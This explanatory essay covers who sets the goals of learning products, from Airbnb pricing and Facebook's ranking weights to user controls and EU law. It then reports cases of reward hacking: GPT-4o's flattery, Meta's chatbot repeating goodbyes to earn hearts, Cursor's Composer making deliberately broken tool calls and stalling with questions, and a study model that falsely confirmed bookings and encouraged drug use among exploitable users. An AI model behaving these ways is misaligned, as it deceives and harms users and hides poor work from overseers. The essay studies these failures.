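*Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing* (2024), by Airbnb staff, describes the aim of the pricing tools as setting competitive prices that meet guests' demand, which should give guests better value and hosts more business. But more business doesn't always mean more profit for hosts. Airbnb earns a percentage of what guests pay and bears none of the hosts' costs. *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (Huang, 2021) estimates that in San Francisco a night's hosting costs the median host $37, mostly in time, and costs a quarter of hosts more than $64.

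Suppose, for example, that the chance of a booking at price *p* is 1 − *p*/300. Expected revenue, *p*(1 − *p*/300), is highest at $150. For a host whose costs are $64 per booked night, expected profit is (*p* − 64)(1 − *p*/300), which is highest at $182. At the higher price, guests book 39% of nights instead of 50%, and the host's average profit rises from $43.00 to $46.41 a night. Revenue falls by about 5%, and so does Airbnb's income. A minimum price of $64 would protect the host from losing money on a booking, but the tool could still set the price at $150.

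Huang simulated a market in which a revenue-maximising algorithm set every price, and found that guests and Airbnb gained while most hosts lost. Kim (2020) modelled hosts' behaviour and found that using Airbnb's algorithm often reduced their profit. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* says, by contrast, that the suggestions are meant to serve each host's own objectives. Pellicano told Upstatement that the team worried about hosts losing out, because a host who kept getting bookings at the minimum price might burn out and leave, which would hurt Airbnb too.

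Neither side has settled the matter. Huang's simulation assumes direct revenue maximisation, which Ye and colleagues tried and dropped. Their replacement is gentler, but it learns from prices and bookings, so it cannot account for a host's time unless the host factors that into the price range. Hosts seem divided. Pellicano recalled that 40% quickly switched Smart Pricing on, while *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) estimates the share at 16.7%. The lower figure is an outsider's guess that counts only hosts with low-priced listings whose prices change daily.

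Huang's most useful result comes from another simulation, in which the platform decided how prices should vary between nights and each host set one base price. Prices, profits and guests' gains came close to what they would be if every host priced perfectly. Airbnb knows much more than a host about demand on a particular weekend in March, but the host knows what a night's work is worth. Unlike the simulated system, Smart Pricing lets the host set only a range and leaves the level within it to the algorithm.

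### Finding problems and solving them

Verganti and colleagues argue that learning loops are taking over *problem solving*, the detailed choices that designers used to make, while people increasingly do what they call *sense making*, deciding which problems are worth solving. Designers also steer each loop as it develops.

The idea goes back to a 1988 dispute between two scholars of creativity. One of them, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had helped write BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from data. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987), he argued that discovery, including finding the problem, is ordinary problem solving and needs no theory of its own. In his view, people come across new problems when something surprises them while they work on old ones, and a program could do the same. Another of his programs, KEKADA, looked for explanations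 whenever a result contradicted its predictions.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, in a reply he reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014). He argued that BACON found regularities only in data that its programmers already knew to contain them, using methods they had supplied. In his view, a creative person has to pick a problem out of vague concerns, care enough to continue, and sometimes refuse the work. He wrote that working on a bomb that could destroy the planet would not be reasonable, however rational each scientific step was. A computer that matched human creativity "should be able to pull its plug if it feels like it". He expected that later programs might meet these conditions.

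This dispute mixes the question of whether a machine can find a problem with the question of who should choose among the possible answers. Only the second matters much for products. Simon has a good case that machines can find problems, and it has become stronger since, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to propose goals and metrics for a product and get sensible ones. Even Pellicano's move from bookings to prices looks like the ordinary search that Simon described. But someone still had to decide how much income a host should risk for a better chance of a booking, and a program's skill at proposing answers doesn't entitle it to choose among them. Verganti and colleagues' thesis is stronger if it is about who ought to decide.

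The thesis slightly oversimplifies how designers work. In *Autonomous Tools and Design*, Seidel, Berente and colleagues (2019) studied designers whose software generates most of the design. They found that these designers did three kinds of work: framing the task, evaluating the output, and adjusting the tool. At the chip makers Intel and AMD, designers set parameters, let the software lay out a whole section of a chip, inspected the result and tried again. Their work continued well after they had framed the task, and they often didn't fully understand how the tool reached its results.

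Airbnb's engineers did similar work. At a weekly meeting, someone would bring a few listings that the model had priced too high or too low, and the group would try to work out why. Sometimes the photographs explained it, because one flat was bright and its neighbour was drab. Unlike a chip designer, who can inspect a layout before anyone manufactures it, Airbnb's staff see only a handful of the millions of prices, after the model has set them.

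### Where the neat division breaks down

In practice, the metric often determines the goal by default, although Verganti and colleagues assume that people choose a goal first and then look for a way to measure it. Simon described how this happens in an account of his first research project, a 1935 study of how Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying the people who led activities there. According to economic theory, officials should have compared the benefit of spending one more dollar on each. Nobody did, and Simon couldn't see how anyone could. Instead, those in charge of each area wanted more money for their own. Simon concluded that people in organisations make hard decisions manageable by adopting the partial, more easily measured goals of their own units.

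A product team with its own metric is in much the same position. Pellicano called booking regret a good proxy for how much hosts would trust Airbnb, and the team aimed to reduce it with every new model. The target is sensible, but a host could distrust Airbnb for reasons that booking regret doesn't capture, such as guests who treat the house badly. Once a team's job is to lower one number, someone has to deliberately revisit what the number was for.

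A second difficulty is that users' reactions can become part of the objective. Airbnb's loss function compares each suggestion with the price in the host's calendar. When a host uses Smart Pricing, the algorithm may have set that price. Unless the engineers correct for this, the model's earlier choices become part of the standard for judging its later ones. The host's own view of the room's worth then has less and less influence on the data, although nobody decided that it should.

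People also approve goals whose consequences they can't foresee. Tech Brew (2021) reported on a study of Smart Pricing and the gap in earnings between Black and white hosts. Among hosts who switched the tool on, the gap shrank by 71%. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to switch it on, so the gap across all hosts widened. The loss function didn't account for who would adopt the tool, and checking individual prices would not have revealed the problem. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* adds that the researchers thought the fairest tool would take the host's race into account, which US policy does not permit. Lawmakers had good reasons to limit what the algorithm could use, but that limit also had side effects.

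Despite these difficulties, people, not the algorithm, still choose the goals. But they can make such a choice without noticing it, and even a good choice may need revising once they see the results.

### Facebook's point system

The weights in a reward can show values more plainly than any statement of purpose. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and hoped they would spend that time better.

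Engineers had to turn that phrase into numbers. A ranking system of this kind estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of several ways, and adds up the estimates:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reshare) + *w*₃ × P(comment) + …

The algorithm estimates the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights *w*. According to internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed and the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the two people in the interaction were.

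Suppose a particular user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of commenting on it, and a 5% chance of liking a political provocation and a 3% chance of commenting on that. With Facebook's weights of 1 point for a like and 30 for a comment, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the provocation scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. If a comment counted for 5 points, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.20, and the photograph would come first. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on how much someone thinks a comment is worth, and there is no neutral value to use instead.

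A comment is a reasonable sign of social interaction, but people also comment when they are furious. In the documents, Facebook data scientists warn that the change was rewarding outrage and harming political and news content in particular. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found a similar pattern on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election, when posts about political opponents tended to attract more engagement. That evidence is correlational, and the researchers couldn't separate users' tastes from the effects of the platforms' ranking.

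Facebook's staff revised the weights. The Washington Post reported that an angry-face reaction had counted as much as five likes since 2017, and that a series of cuts brought its weight to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their overall activity held steady. So the earlier weight had done harm for little commercial benefit. It lasted three years because people, not the algorithm, had to decide to change it, and those with the authority to do so disagreed.

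### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed users, whereas Facebook's documents show what its staff thought of the ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected about ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had put at the top of each user's feed, and about ten that the user would have seen in a feed that simply showed the newest posts first. Participants said what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. The team had registered its analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

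The political posts that the algorithm selected were more likely than those in the chronological feed to express anger (62% against 52%) and hostility towards the other political side (46% against 38%). Users said that these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all topics, but not its political posts. The algorithm therefore served users passably overall but poorly on politics, where its influence matters most to other people.

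*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data that volunteers supplied through a browser extension, and also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared them with what the ranking amplified. It traced the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself. If that is right, predicting clicks more accurately would not solve the problem.

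One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the posts they had collected. Anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents all fell, but the new ranking may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with. Someone still has to choose between a feed that provokes people and one that reinforces their opinions. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want. They may ask for serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it. Their answers are a better guide to their considered wishes than clicks, but a company can't collect them millions of times an hour.

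### Who else could have a say?

Since May 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Publishing the rules lets people hold the company to them. If a chatbot flatters a user, for example, the user can point to the passage against flattery. Facebook's users could not do this in 2018 because the weights it used to rank posts were not public.

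The weakness of OpenAI's Model Spec is that the company writes the rules and can rewrite them. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, while the reward determines what behaviour training encourages. For example, the Spec already warned against flattery when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Publishing the metrics and reward weights as well would help outsiders spot such conflicts, but it would also make the system easier for spammers and competitors to exploit.

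**User controls.** Airbnb's price range is a strong control because the algorithm can't override it, even when a price outside the range would earn the host more. Many other controls are weaker. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention, which changes what an automated system does in one case or for a limited time, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system itself. Fixing the price for one weekend is an intervention. Herrmann argues that interventions should be exceptions, and that a system that routinely needs them should be reconfigured or replaced. A viewer who presses "not interested" every evening is intervening routinely, but only the company can reconfigure the system.

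Controls also take effort to use. When Airbnb let hosts set an automatic last-minute discount in 2019, most ignored it, and Huang estimated that about half of hosts found it too difficult to vary prices as a date approached. More settings would not have helped them much, though a few well-chosen ones might have. Seidel and colleagues describe how researchers at Adobe reduced about 100 parameters in a plant-drawing program to three sliders. The sliders make the program usable, but their designers decide what a user can ask for.

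**Consent to learning.** An opt-out from training lets users decide whether the product learns from them, though much depends on the default. When Anthropic asked users of Claude's consumer versions in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats, the permission switch was already on, so people who clicked through quickly without changing it gave consent. The argument for such a default is that models improve with real conversations and most people would never get round to opting in. Critics can object that when someone in a hurry leaves the switch on, this is poor evidence of agreement.

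Opting out keeps a person's data from being used, but the product they use still changes based on what it learns from others. For example, a code editor might, like Cursor's Tab, benefit from showing a suggestion only if people accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose half of its users share their data and accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, while the other half opt out and would accept it only 10% of the time. The overall acceptance rate would be 20%, so the editor should not show the suggestion. But because it learns only from the first group, it shows the suggestion to everyone, and opting out has made the product worse for those who did so. A company could reduce this problem by surveying a sample of them, with their permission.

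Article 27 of the **EU's Digital Services Act** covers online platforms that use recommender systems, but exempts small firms. A platform must explain in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters that determine what users see, including which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranking appears. Under Article 38, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behaviour.

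These duties have an advantage over voluntary controls because a company can't withdraw them when they become inconvenient. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice in place. The apps had been returning people to the profiled feed. But the company still designs the ranking, and neither article gives users or regulators a say in its objective. A platform can comply with Article 27 by stating that it ranks posts by expected engagement, without revealing that a comment counts as much as 30 likes. It can comply with Article 38 by showing everyone the most popular posts, which may be just as angry.

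**Participation.** More ambitious proposals would let users or a representative group of citizens help choose the goals. The case for this is strongest when a product affects people who have no control over its settings, as a feed does through its political content. In an early attempt, Facebook promised in 2009 to treat user votes on its policies as binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on whether to end the system, and 88% of them wanted to keep it. The threshold was about 300 million voters, so the result wasn't binding, and Facebook ended the system.

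A small, representative panel avoids the turnout problem. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people from different countries to judge its models' answers, compared their judgments with the Model Spec, and changed some passages of the Spec where the two differed. Panels like this can address questions that a yes-or-no vote can't, such as how a chatbot should handle a contested political topic. But they are slower than a loop that updates every few hours, and a thousand people can't represent every group that a global product affects. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which of the panel's judgments to adopt. A panel would have more power if the company had to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or if the panel could add questions about the reward itself to the agenda.

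## What happens when the chosen measure is not what people want?

A reward is a proxy for what people want, no matter who chooses it, and a proxy that works well at first can fail later simply because the algorithm gets better at increasing the score. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT that early users had liked turned out to flatter people and encourage their worst impulses. Cursor and Meta have described smaller failures of the same kind in enough detail to show where each reward went wrong.

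### Why a proxy can help first and harm later

Suppose a chatbot's developers want useful answers, and they reward answers that get a thumbs-up. They score usefulness from 0 to 100. Of the answers the model might write, 99% are honest, with usefulness spread evenly between 20 and 60. The percentage of users who give an honest answer a thumbs-up equals its usefulness score, so 45% of users approve of an answer that scores 45. The other 1% of answers are pure flattery, which scores 0 for usefulness but gets a thumbs-up from 80% of users.

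Before replying, the software drafts several answers and sends the one most likely to get a thumbs-up. Comparing more drafts means optimising harder.

| Drafts compared | Average thumbs-up rate | Average usefulness | Chance that the user gets flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 1% |
| 2 | 47% | 46 | 2% |
| 8 | 57% | 51 | 8% |
| 32 | 65% | 43 | 28% |
| 200 | 77% | 8 | 87% |

Users benefit from extra drafts up to about eight, because the software mostly picks good honest answers over weak ones. Beyond that, honest answers have little room left to improve, and each extra draft mainly adds another chance of flattery. The thumbs-up rate rises throughout the table, so a team that watched only that rate would not notice when extra drafts began to make users worse off.

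When the chosen measure is not what people want, the result can be *reward hacking*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, defines as earning high predicted reward without correspondingly high real value. In many products the reward comes from a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. According to the review, fitting existing ratings well isn't enough, because optimisation steers the product towards unusual answers for which the predictions may be wrong.

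Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and Meta tested on them versions of the chatbot optimised for hearts to different degrees. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, then built three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

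| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When training gave hearts the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

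Hearts had looked like an excellent proxy. New users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, and the reward model's scores closely tracked the hearts that ten versions of the chatbot received (a correlation of 0.95). But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a measure that is good for comparing models can still be a poor target for training them. Unlike the made-up example, the experiment doesn't show an initial benefit, since helpfulness fell even at the lower weight. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it too came from a reward model.

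On Meta's platform for chatting with AI characters, one version of the model scored higher on the reward model but lowered engagement, the company's own metric. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. Successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. Yet in a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta has since tried to keep the win rate below 65%, a limit based largely on this one failure. The live test revealed the problem because it measured engagement, which the company wanted to increase, but it would not have revealed a conflict between engagement and users' own interests.

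### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model. In the last stage of training, several reward signals scored the model's answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. As with Facebook's point system, the result depended on each signal's weight.

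The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

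Training can start to favor flattery without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes at about 43%. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

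OpenAI then reviewed the update. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same thumbs ratings it had just been trained to raise. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it.

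The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the good numbers or on the unease of a few experts. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation |
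| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its full account |

OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

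This version of GPT-4o was a periodic update that OpenAI had trained partly on user feedback. The model did not keep learning in use, so a thumbs-up did not make the next day's answers more flattering. Staff chose the signals, saw the test results and approved the release, so they had several chances to stop it. When a product releases a new checkpoint every few hours, testers have much less time to report a vague concern.

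### How much of the flattery comes from feedback?

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. Later research suggests that feedback only partly explains sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested checkpoints from each stage of training for three open models. Before any training on preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models picked up most of their sycophancy earlier, from general text and example answers.

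Those models learned from fixed datasets rather than from the reactions of a live product's users, and it matters who gives the ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human judgments. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values, raters favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer match to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

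Even a slight preference can grow under optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for an idealised case with unlimited data and exact optimisation. The direction of the change, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward. For weak optimisation of strength β,

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*

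where *p* is the share of answers that already agree with the user and *g* is how much more reward those answers earn on average. If a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and endorsing it earns 0.5 more, then β = 0.5 adds about 4 percentage points. Any positive *g* starts the drift. The thumbs signal therefore probably amplified a tendency that GPT-4o already had, which is also how OpenAI put it.

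### Composer's two loopholes

Cursor retrained its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses about every five hours. Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its reward, neither of which involved pleasing anyone.

Composer makes tool calls, such as requests to read a file, and some of them are invalid and fail. Its engineers originally left those examples out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success on a hard task is 20%. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call in effect scores 0 because it is left out of the data. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even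 though they are never rewarded. The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for a real attempt.

Clarifying questions were a subtler problem. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a bad edit could lower it but a question could not. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Under the reward, another question never scored worse than a risky edit, and without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. The engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward, but they have not published the new formula.

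One possible fix is to penalize questions. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected score than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%. If a question scores −0.4 instead, the threshold drops to 30%. Cursor's Tab feature also scores 0 when it suggests nothing, but this does no harm because the programmer just keeps typing, whereas someone who has given Composer a task is waiting for code.

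### Do live users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can learn to exploit every part of the production system, but that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users object when their work goes wrong, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

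The argument is fairly convincing for code, because a programmer who asked for a bug fix and got a broken tool call will notice quickly. But engineers found the excess of clarifying questions through their own monitoring. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, also argues that signals taken directly from users reduce reward hacking. Training on these signals raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for a reward model. But the signals were based on how long people watched, so the result can't show whether viewers were glad of the extra time.

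Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and dislike it. Flattery is easy to notice, but many people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the version that gave them worse advice. The experiment measured people's intentions just after one conversation, not what they did later. In a larger version, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants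 and again found that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to make amends.

Ratings from actual use follow a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and to flag those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that strangers were conspiring against them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to flagged conversations, including those in which they appeared to have already adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users therefore tended to rate harmful conversations highly unless they recognised the harm.

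In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

Part of the problem is that a thumbs-up conveys so little. People also explain what they want in their next message, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on such comments together with users' earlier conversations. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, not a system that kept learning from its users. Developers can learn from a written correction what was wrong with an answer, but people who are pleased to hear that they were right won't write one.

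### When only a few users are easy to exploit

A product can serve most people well and still learn to harm a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on the good and bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The conversations covered therapy-style talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

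When all the simulated users were easy to exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the reservation software always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

In the therapy conversations, the team then made only 2% of users exploitable. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful that they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, while the others approved of sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and advise everyone else properly. It told the two groups apart by background details suggesting, for example, that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

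Such a small group is enough because a model that can tell its members from other users can please everyone. If 98 of 100 people respond well to sound advice and the other 2 to encouragement, treating everyone the same way pleases at most 98. Giving sound advice to the 98 and encouragement to the 2 pleases all 100. The presence of the 98 doesn't protect the 2, because the model can treat the 2 differently and still please the rest.

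The obvious safeguards worked poorly. The model trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

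Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable, and they considered parts of the set-up unrealistic. They got the same basic result with other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Their experiment shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it would happen with real people.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 supply some of the missing evidence from real users. Meta's experiment with hearts showed that their feedback can teach a chatbot a hack. The extra hearts came mainly from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence. On Meta's character platform, Nie and colleagues judged models that predict thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward, because users tended to skip the rating after a clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation,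 when pleasantries are common. Meta used these predictions only to help choose which sample answers to train on. Sharma and colleagues found real people approving of conversations that risked harming them, something Williams and colleagues had needed to assume.

Memory could help a model identify which users to target. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The users were invented, and the models did not learn during the test. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on live feedback singles out the people who are easiest to exploit. To find out, a company would have to compare the answers that different kinds of users receive to the same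 question, because an average such as hearts per message would look good whether or not the model was singling people out.

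## What happens when the product changes the people it learns from?

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to find the simulated users who were easiest to please, but it didn't change them. A product in real use can also change people, making them easier to please or just easier to predict. If a video app keeps suggesting cooking videos, some viewers will take up cooking. Their later clicks will seem to confirm that the app was right, and the app will learn from those clicks even though it partly caused them.

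### Predictions that help to make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use.

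Suppose 20% of viewers would click on a cooking video if the app never promoted cooking. Let θ be the app's prediction of this share. The higher the prediction, the more cooking the app shows, and this exposure raises viewers' actual interest to

0.2 + 0.5θ

The app starts with a prediction of zero and retrains after each round on the clicks it has just observed.

| Round | Prediction in use | Interest that results |
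|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 0.4 the prediction matches the data, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. An engineer who compared its predictions with viewers' clicks would find nothing wrong, although half of the interest comes from the app's own recommendations. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a paper on detecting this kind of drift, notes that a stable model looks optimal on the data it gives rise to. More logs from the same app wouldn't reveal this influence. The engineer would have to withhold cooking recommendations from a random group of new viewers, whose interest would stay at 20%.

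Retraining is certain to settle at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, and is 0.5 in the example. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a high γ means the penalty rises steeply as predictions move away from the best one. *Smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the distance in the example halves every time. If each point of prediction raised interest by 1.2 points instead, the predictions would go from 20% to 44% to 73% and then reach the 100% limit.

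Some situations have no stable point. A traffic app might forecast a clear road, which attracts enough drivers to jam it. After retraining, the app forecasts a jam, drivers stay away, and the road clears. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the conditions on the loss and the sensitivity fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proposes choosing at random from a mixture of models instead, and proves that an approximately stable mixture exists however people react. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reaches stability with exponentially fewer deployments, which is useful in practice because every deployment is a trial on real people.

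A stable model isn't necessarily good for anyone, and it may not be the most accurate one available. Suppose exposure had a stronger effect and interest were 0.2 + 0.7θ. Retraining would settle at about 67%, with an average squared error of 0.22. If the app instead predicted 100%, it would raise interest to 90% and cut its error to 0.10, because viewers who nearly all do the same thing are easy to predict. An algorithm that accounted for its own effect on viewers would find this solution, but plain retraining doesn't, because each round treats the previous round's viewers as fixed.

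### Influence as a way to earn reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when algorithms start to exploit changes that their own behaviour causes in their data. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. It can affect who uses a product, for example if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or what the same readers like. Such shifts are sometimes welcome, as when a driver brakes after a collision warning and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

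One common safeguard is to make a system *myopic*, so that it learns only from its immediate reward and doesn't learn to change people for the sake of later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard with a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a myopic agent should always defect. In a recommender, cooperating would mean giving up a click today in return for a more predictable user tomorrow.

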